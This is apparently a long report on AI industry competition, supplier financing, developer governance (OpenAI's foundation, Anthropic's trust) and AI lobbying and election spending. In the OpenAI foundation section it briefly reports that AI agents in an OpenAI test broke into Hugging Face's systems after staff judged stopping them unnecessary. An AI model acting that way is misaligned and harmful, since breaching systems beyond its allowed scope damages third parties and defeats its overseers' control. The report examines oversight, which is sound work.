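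Measures of China's position in AI vary widely. Chinese models had 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter and 17 percent of recent Hugging Face downloads. They receive 89 percent of US businesses' spending on open models, but open models receive only 4 percent of spending on all models, so Chinese open models receive less than 4 percent of the total.

### What an HHI cannot show

An HHI can badly understate concentration if the analyst defines the market too broadly. An OECD paper on measuring competition gives the example of an industry that contains ten separate monopolies. If each has 10 percent of the industry, the HHI is only 1,000, even though every customer has just one supplier. A figure for all text processed by AI models could mislead in a similar way, because it combines cheap routine work, which dozens of models can do, with difficult programming, for which a customer may trust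 only two or three.

The index also treats every sale as if it went to a loyal customer. Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. According to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent paid any AI company. The overlap must be at least:

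44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 percent

So at least half of the businesses that bought AI paid both companies. They already have a second supplier, which gives them some protection if one of them raises its prices.

Customers can also have power. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Buyers that large may be able to negotiate because losing them would hurt the developers, whereas a small firm that pays the list price has no leverage.

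Anthropic's high share may reflect better models. Menlo Ventures says that for now "money follows capability." Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in a year despite its chips, cloud and large profits, which supports this view. But Google's customers went mostly to two companies that were already bigger in this market, not to newcomers.

### How far behind open models are

The quality of open-weight models helps determine how much the leading developers can charge, because a company can adapt one instead of paying for access to a closed model.

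In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures the gap between open and closed models in days. He takes an open model's score on an index of AI capabilities and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

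The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag had grown to 93 days by December 3, and it would reach 458 days if no better open model appeared for another year.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it put the average since the start of the year at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make open models look better than they are. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model was six to seven months behind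 in cybersecurity.

All these comparisons exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Businesses pay a great deal to use closed models that are only a few months ahead of open ones. Menlo Ventures finds that open models handle 19 percent of businesses' use but receive only 4 percent of the spending, because they are cheaper. A million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, cost about $0.13 on average from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one, according to 观察者网. Most customers could cut their bills by switching to models a few months behind the newest closed ones, which still receive most of the spending.

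Open models keep pressure on the leading developers only if companies continue to publish new ones. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without releasing the weights. Companies can't recall published weights, but a model puts less pressure on the leaders as it ages. The pressure also comes from few companies, since Moonshot alone receives 61 percent of US spending on open models.

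### Prices and switching

The price of using AI models has fallen fast. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as the original GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. Kharazian reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 21 percent in one month in the fall of 2026.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they look, although defenders of the current market would expect them. Better chips and software make models cheaper to run, and even a monopolist would usually pass on some of that saving. The average price can also fall because customers are choosing cheaper models. A better test is whether the leaders' prices are close to their costs, but outsiders can rarely see those costs. Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July 2026 while charging more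 per token, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*. Customers may think the quality is worth the higher price. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase that Mozilla recorded for an open model.

Businesses seem willing to change developers. Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI among Ramp's customers in May, by 41 percent to 39, and by August OpenAI was gaining again. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concludes from the data that business customers move easily between developers as performance and prices change. This fits the evidence that most consumers who pay for a subscription leave the provider within a year.

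Agents may make switching harder. A business that lets AI agents handle whole tasks needs an "orchestration platform," software that assigns the agents work and connects them to the company's files and tools. Moving to another platform can mean rebuilding those connections. Marshall (2026) surveyed companies in August for *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent platform, 52 made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's.

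These samples are small, and a company with a main platform is not necessarily locked in to it. Among the companies that named a main platform, 33 percent named OpenAI, 24 percent Google, and only 11 percent Anthropic. The company that earns the most from API access is therefore not the one whose platform the most customers build their agents around. If lock-in develops, today's spending shares may be a poor guide to who benefits.

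Moving to open models brings its own difficulties. In a Mozilla-commissioned survey of software developers, 79 percent used open models, but those models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, which 27 percent mentioned, while only 17 percent said the models did not perform well enough.

Relatively few customers adapt open models to their own needs. In 2026, 10 percent of AI developers did further training on a model, up from 6 percent a year earlier, and 91 percent of those relied on an outside partner. Some companies have built successful products by adapting open models, including the American coding company Cursor, which uses a Chinese open model as a base. Such a company can enter the market for AI applications at a small fraction of a frontier developer's cost, but it depends on someone else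 to train the next base model.

### Entering at the frontier

Training a frontier model is a much harder way to enter the industry. Menlo Ventures estimates that by September 2026 businesses were spending $177 billion a year on using AI, or $1.70 for every $1 spent on developing models. That implies the industry was spending roughly $100 billion a year on development. Developers may still be unprofitable, because they also pay to run the models for customers.

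Business spending on AI has more than quintupled in a year. A market growing this fast could in principle support more developers, despite the worry that training costs will outgrow revenue and leave room for only one firm. So far, most of the growth has gone to three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose combined share of this spending rose from 50 percent in 2025 to 69 percent in 2026.

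SpaceX is the best recent example of a newcomer. Its AI business, which Kharazian calls SpaceXAI, had 6.3 percent of Ramp's business customers in October 2026, up from 4.1 percent a month earlier. Kharazian thinks it could follow Anthropic's path and become a third major competitor in a two-company race, which would push prices down. He also says it has an "immense compute advantage." SpaceX could afford that much computing power because it had an established rocket business and a $75 billion share offering. Its rise shows that a very rich company can enter the frontier, but it is little evidence that a startup could.

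Amazon is another wealthy entrant. It published Ergo, the leading American open model, on December 1. It also owns the largest outside stake in Anthropic, but an HHI would treat the two companies as unrelated competitors.

Accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD could reduce the industry's dependence on Nvidia. But they need the same advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's chips, so chip design could become much more competitive without any increase in competition among packaging or memory suppliers.

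Getting electricity is another obstacle to building data centers. Akimitsu cites research showing that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. Newcomers cannot quickly buy the advantage held by companies that already have connected sites.

Newcomers can enter even the most concentrated markets, given time. Gallium occurs in tiny amounts in the ore used to make aluminum. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, an intermediate product, yet recover almost none of the gallium in it. Adding recovery equipment to existing plants would require no new mines. But Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived, and a new producer could be undercut in the same way. Akimitsu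 therefore suggests that governments guarantee a buyer or a minimum price.

### Public computing

Governments could also help newcomers by paying for computing power, as some antimonopoly advocates propose. But private companies spend roughly $100 billion a year on developing models, so a public program of $1 billion a year would add only about 1 percent. In February 2026, OpenAI alone announced $110 billion in new investment.

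A public program can do more if it does not try to match frontier models. Mozilla points to Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Releasing all three is unusual even among open models. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

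Many useful models are also small. The median model in Longpre and colleagues' 2025 download data had about 406 million parameters, while the mean was around 20 billion because a few very large models raised it. Some useful models did not need a frontier developer's budget, including the speech models a New Zealand broadcaster built for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that farmers in East Africa use to diagnose cassava disease on a phone without an internet connection.

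Infrastructure costs are the most common complaint among people who use open models, so public money would probably help more of them if it were spent on running and adapting existing models than on training a competitor to Claude or GPT. Those users would still rely on companies such as Moonshot and Amazon to keep publishing new weights.

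## How much control investors and suppliers have over the developers

Amazon sells Anthropic computing power, competes with it, and owns a larger stake in it than any other outside company, but has no vote in choosing Anthropic's directors. A supplier without votes can still have influence if it attaches conditions to future funding, lends money on strict terms, or is too hard to replace.

### What the FTC found

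The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, examined the early partnerships in unusual detail. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over information about their deals. It published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). To protect trade secrets, the staff redacted many details and often described a contract term without naming the companies that agreed to it.

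The cloud companies had equity in the developers or rights to their profits, and some also received a share of the developers' revenue. At least one could advise its developer, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

Other terms limited how developers could sell their own models. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model to its direct customers before putting it on its partner's cloud, or offer them a much better model than the ones available there.

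Several partnerships also gave the cloud companies access to core model technology, and the companies could see financial data from their partners that competitors could not. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

The developers promised to buy cloud services in return for investment. According to public accounts, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Anthropic also committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud in return for Amazon's first $4 billion. One cloud company saw little risk in building data centers for its partner, because it could use them itself or rent them to others if the partner ran out of money.

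FTC staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal. They suggested watching whether cloud companies held back computing power from their partners' rivals, and whether contracts and technical barriers made it hard for developers to switch cloud providers.

### How the deals stand now

| Partnership | FTC study, January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion invested; Microsoft the exclusive cloud provider since 2019 | Microsoft owns about 27 percent; no exclusivity |
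| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion invested | Amazon owns 14.6 percent, without votes; Anthropic's primary cloud |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion invested | Google owns 13.4 percent, without votes; up to $10 billion more available |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Not covered | $50 billion investment and $38 billion cloud deal announced |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Not covered | $30 billion investment announced |
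| Nvidia and Anthropic | Not covered | Nvidia owns non-voting shares |

Microsoft has lost the most control, since OpenAI can now buy computing from Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI's $38 billion cloud deal with Amazon made it less dependent on Microsoft. The Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* criticizes the deal for binding OpenAI to another dominant cloud company, but a developer with several large suppliers can play them off against each other.

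Anthropic's contracts give its suppliers leverage. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the agreements that Anthropic published with its prospectus. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Anthropic could lose some of this funding if it missed its targets or chose another company's chips.

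Anthropic removed some of these conditions when it went public. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion in stock and AMD bought $2.5 billion, and both purchases counted toward funding they had already promised. Anthropic now has that money in cash, so the two suppliers can no longer withhold it.

Broadcom is a lender as well as a supplier and shareholder. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chip equipment from Broadcom, which will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of IOU, in place of rent. Interest is 9 percent a year, or 13 percent on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period." Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash. Each quarter the amount goes onto the debt, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow over five years to:

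$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ = about $1.56 billion

It would grow to about $1.90 billion at 13 percent. These terms give Broadcom a strong position if Anthropic ever struggles to pay. But Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Circular financing

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back, records it as sales, and still owns shares in the developer. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, it reports a $7 billion profit. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $3 billion for shares it values at $10 billion.

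This can make the chipmaker's growth look better than it is. If other customers bought $50 billion of chips both last year and this year, the developer's $10 billion of purchases this year would raise total sales by 20 percent, to $60 billion.

The two companies also come to depend on each other. If the developer has no other source of money next year, the chipmaker must invest again or its sales will fall 17 percent, back to $50 billion. The developer has a reason to keep buying from a supplier that funds it.

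If demand for AI falls and the developer fails, the chipmaker writes off $10 billion of shares. That turns the $7 billion profit into a $3 billion loss, which is what the chips cost to make. Investors who bought the chipmaker's stock because of its 20 percent growth could lose much more.

Such a deal can still be sound. If the developer uses the chips to earn $15 billion from its own customers, it can pay for the next order itself, and the chipmaker's shares in the developer may turn out to be a bargain. The danger is greatest when most of a developer's money comes from its suppliers rather than its customers.

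OpenAI's February 2026 funding was the largest example of suppliers investing in a developer. Amazon and Nvidia, which both supply OpenAI with computing, promised $80 billion of the $110 billion total, almost three quarters. Anthropic's November share sales relied much less on suppliers. Seven technology companies provided $26 billion, about 22 percent of the nearly $120 billion raised, and most of the rest came from public investors. The total includes extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

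Even so, Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years, according to Zinner, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is almost eight times the $117 billion it expects to keep from the share sales after expenses. Anthropic can cover the approximately $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026, but to pay the rest it will need revenue it has not yet earned or more money from investors.

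A fall in Anthropic's value would also hurt its backers. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon also held notes convertible into 1.84 billion Anthropic shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, 2026).

Outsiders would find it hard to trace how losses might spread. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings from 2026 and found 18 business relationships, but both sides named only four of them. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but does not name it in the prospectus. Amazon and Anthropic also recorded values for the same notes that differed by $15.7 billion.

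FTC staff called the practice "circular spending" and thought cloud companies might use it to limit their losses on both the investments and the data centers. They studied three partnerships separately and did not estimate what would happen to banks or the stock market if many such deals failed together.

### What a bust could do

After the panic of 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many bankrupt American railroads into a few large systems. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, expects dominant AI companies to absorb their rivals in a similar way after a bust, unless regulators act first.

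Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, so if funding became scarce, they could buy a struggling developer, hire its researchers, or take over data centers it could no longer afford. The AI Now Institute argues that these companies can survive short-term losses and are likely to gain in the long run, because developers need more and more cloud computing. A company that already rents computing to a struggling developer, lends it money and owns shares in it would be well placed in any rescue talks.

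Past busts also left behind infrastructure that was useful to many other businesses. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the benefits of an AI bust would probably be shared less widely, because hyperscalers are better placed than earlier infrastructure owners to keep the gains. Open-weight models might be an exception, because they would remain usable after their developers failed.

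Mark Jamison, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects the idea that large companies stifle innovation. His *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (2026) calls warnings about a few firms dominating AI "mostly wrong." He was not responding to Wheeler, but his argument suggests a reply. A large company that bought a failing developer might keep its research going, while bankruptcy could scatter its staff and waste years of work.

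That reply is convincing only if no other buyer is available. A sale to a company with no frontier models of its own would save the research without removing a competitor. Wheeler's scenario also assumes that the giants would still have money to spend after a bust, but a bust would hurt them too. OpenAI provides about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, and Amazon's Anthropic holdings could lose much of their value.

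A government could keep developers independent by bailing them out, but Scherer argues in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, that this would make other people absorb the losses from the industry's "dubious gamble." If governments refused bailouts and did nothing about mergers, the largest companies might be the only buyers left for struggling developers. Refusing bailouts therefore works better alongside the early action Wheeler wants.

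### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's investors have no formal power to choose its directors. The OpenAI Foundation holds that power through a special class of shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, had a say in the 2025 restructuring because they oversee charitable assets. Fortune (2025) reported that both agreed not to oppose the plan after winning concessions.

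The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the other main terms:

- The company needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
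- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or giving up its right to appoint directors.

The memorandum gives the foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word for removing them, so other shareholders might also have some power to remove a director.

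OpenAI's history shows that legal authority over a developer may not be enough to control it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employees who wanted to follow, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. Microsoft had no vote in these decisions, but it had the money and computing power to make its offer credible.

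Critics doubted that the restructured foundation would do better. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in 2026, when Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and that nobody at the company had resisted.

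Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony but remains worried. Its September review found that everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In such a dispute, most of the foundation's directors would be overruling a board they also sit on. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes a condition that OpenAI have a second director who serves only the foundation within a year, but OpenAI had not named one after ten months. The campaign's review also found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members all work part-time.

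The cyberattack on Hugging Face, which helped prompt Amodei's September call for a slowdown, was a serious test of OpenAI's safety oversight. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents later broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has said the safety committee will oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the warning signs in time to act.

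The foundation therefore has the deciding vote at OpenAI and has used some of its power. Whether it could win a serious fight with management is much less clear, because the foundation and the company share many directors, and because the staff and a major supplier sided with Altman in the last such fight.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying the charity. He also accused Microsoft of helping them through its $10 billion investment in 2023. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case.

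Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was too late, because his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit business began in 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. But according to the FTC study, Microsoft's profits were reportedly still capped at $92 billion in January 2025, which complicates Musk's account.

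The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, and Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer (Fortune, 2026). The verdict made a stock market listing easier for OpenAI, but it did not settle whether a charity may lawfully turn its research into a business worth more than $1 trillion.

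### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the arrangement "novel." A limited liability company owned by the seven co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, and ordinary shareholders have the rest. That single share carries no right to profits, and its portion of the vote stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues.

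The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders can choose all three directors if they agree among themselves. The trust elects the other four, so neither the founders nor the investors can replace a majority of the board through the general vote. This gives the trust more formal power than the mission body at any other listed developer.

That power has some limits. Filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may not be able to fill the decisive seat on its own. It has also had its current rights only since February 2026, too short a time to know how it would act if safety and profit conflicted.

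The trustees answer mostly to each other, since they appoint new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. This protects them from investors but also gives the public no way to replace them. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Anthropic says recent appointees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

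Rijo reports that two charities that own Anthropic stock have permanently given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares, which adds somewhat to his influence.

### Founders' control at Meta, SpaceX and Google

According to *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), Mark Zuckerberg has more than 60 percent of the votes at Meta, so all the other shareholders together could not outvote him. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and its June 2026 listing did little to change that, because the $75 billion offering gave new shareholders only about 4 percent of the company. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes through special shares. None of these companies has an independent foundation or trust that elects its directors.

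Renta, of the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform, argues that recent state laws have made company insiders even harder to challenge. In 2025, Delaware made it easier for insiders to avoid scrutiny of deals in which they have a conflict of interest. Texas, where Musk moved SpaceX, now lets companies block most shareholder lawsuits against insiders unless the people suing own a very large amount of stock.

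Founders with this much control can resist investors who want quick profits, but they can also ignore investors who worry about safety, so whether this control makes AI safer depends almost entirely on the founder.

### What a stock market listing changes

Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and can make its stock less attractive to employees. Anthropic's public shareholders can put this pressure on the company even though the trust and the founders choose the board.

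A listing also forces a company to disclose more. Broadcom's loan terms and Google's revenue conditions became public because Anthropic had to file the contracts, although it blacked out many of the prices and targets.

In June 2026 OpenAI said "it may be a while" before it lists its shares. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation would keep its power to appoint and remove directors after a listing, and that the safety committee would keep its power over releases. Under the California memorandum, investors could not take away the foundation's sole right to appoint directors simply by buying shares. The foundation would have to agree to give up that right, and California's attorney general would have at least 21 days to review the decision.

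## Whether AI money buys policy

AI companies and their investors spend heavily to influence the laws they must obey. This spending has helped them reach officials, but it has helped much less in winning close elections. By early December 2026, Congress had not granted the industry's main request, a federal law overriding state AI laws.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. Most of the 2025 figures below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, a review of those reports by the political reform group Issue One. Amazon's total is from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Anthropic's is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The figures for the second quarter of 2026 are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than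 $230,000 per Day* (2026), except Amazon's, which Quartz (2026) reported.

| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.0 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $4.4 million |
| Alphabet | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $3.0 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |

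The older technology companies still spend the most on lobbying, but the AI specialists' spending is growing faster. Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much in 2025 as in 2024. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, almost 60 percent more than a year earlier.

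Different analysts get different totals from the same filings. POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. For Alphabet in 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $13.1 million, well below Issue One's figure. The analysts may be counting different subsidiaries or outside lobbying firms, so comparing figures from one analyst is safer than comparing figures from different analysts.

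These totals also cover every subject a company lobbies on. Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, so its $26.3 million is far more than it spent on AI policy. Bloomberg Government's record figure of $130 million for 2025 is for lobbying on AI as an issue, which energy companies, hospitals and military contractors now do too. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs a lobbying firm, told Bloomberg Government that there is "no such thing as an AI client." Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, but many worked for companies that only use AI.

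### Access, and officials with a stake

Six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Industry leaders often have direct access to the government without a lobbyist. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House council that advises on AI. Issue One says the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026.

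David Sacks had a more direct role in policy as President Trump's AI adviser. Federal criminal law bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their finances unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. The White House gave Sacks waivers in 2025 for his work on crypto and AI. He sold some holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Issue One found that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. A waiver makes such work legal but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Still, the holdings don't show why Sacks opposed state AI laws, since many people without such investments oppose them too.

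The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, thinks AI companies gained influence over policy by joining a rush of corporate donors to Trump's inauguration (*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). Nvidia seems to fit this pattern. The White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China in the same year that Nvidia multiplied its lobbying budget. But the administration also had its own reasons to help American AI companies, so the timing alone doesn't show whether Nvidia's lobbying caused the reversal.

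Access to officials also failed to protect companies when the government wanted something else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had to take models offline while it negotiated. The government also delayed OpenAI's latest model. According to Axios, Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department that quarter, and OpenAI spent more on lobbying than ever before.

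### Two election networks

Two networks of political committees account for most of the AI industry's election spending. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and copied the structure of Fairshake, a crypto industry network that put about $200 million into the 2024 elections. Its main super PAC gives money to two other committees, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In mid-October 2026, a fourth committee, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favor data centers.

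Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, his co-founder at Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave at least $25 million between them. The Brockmans gave this money themselves, though news stories often call it OpenAI's.

*Leading the Future*, a profile on Citation Needed's site tracking technology companies' political spending, finds that the network's super PACs reported raising $80.8 million. The network told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). The difference may include pledges and money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors.

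Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which has several super PACs. Brad Carson, who heads the nonprofit, says it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including gifts from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Public First Action does not disclose its donors either, so the public knows about Anthropic's gifts only because Anthropic announced them.

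Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The $40 million total is more than 11 times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Some accounts give only $20 million because they predate the second gift. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC. He and five Anthropic employees together gave it more than $2.2 million, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026).

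Anthropic said Public First could not spend the company's $40 million on elections. The money pays for educating the public about AI policy. It can still help campaigns indirectly, because the nonprofit can use it for educational work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

The networks disagree less about policy than their fights suggest. Both support some rules, including protections for children online. Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably override state laws, so they differ mainly over how much Congress should require in return for overriding them.

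### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks' most expensive fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken it. Leading the Future supported the final version but tried to keep Bores out of Congress because he had pushed for a stronger one.

Published totals for the race range from about $21 million to more than $29 million. Nearly all of the difference is in the money that supported Bores, because every detailed count puts Leading the Future's spending against him at about $8 million:

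- Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts only the two networks and gets $21.3 million, which leaves about $13 million from Public First.
- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's share at about $15 million, for a total of about $23 million.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, includes other super PACs that favor AI safety rules, which together spent $19 million for Bores.
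- InternetUA's figure of more than $29 million came out three weeks after Rogelberg's, so it may include later filings.

The best estimate is that about $8 million was spent against Bores and $19 million to $21 million for him, with most of the supporting money coming from Public First.

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, even though Bores's outside supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. The $8 million may not have decided the race, since Lasher was already the favorite and received $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Leading the Future also gained little on policy, because Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. He told the AI companies on election night that he would not take his cues from either of them.

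### Why win rates mislead

By early July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates in primaries. Twenty-five had won, one had lost (Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois), and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

These records say little about the power of money, because most of the candidates would probably have won anyway. If each of the 26 whose primaries were over had started with a 95 percent chance (an invented figure), the expected number of winners without any AI money would have been:

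26 × 0.95 = 24.7

Backing 25 winners is then what we would expect if the money had no effect. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) explains that political committees give small amounts to near-certain winners to buy or reward their loyalty, which also makes the committees look powerful. The strategy can still be useful to a donor, because a legislator in a safe seat may be grateful for the help and serve for decades.

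Close races would be a fairer test, but AI groups mostly avoided them in the general election. A week before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

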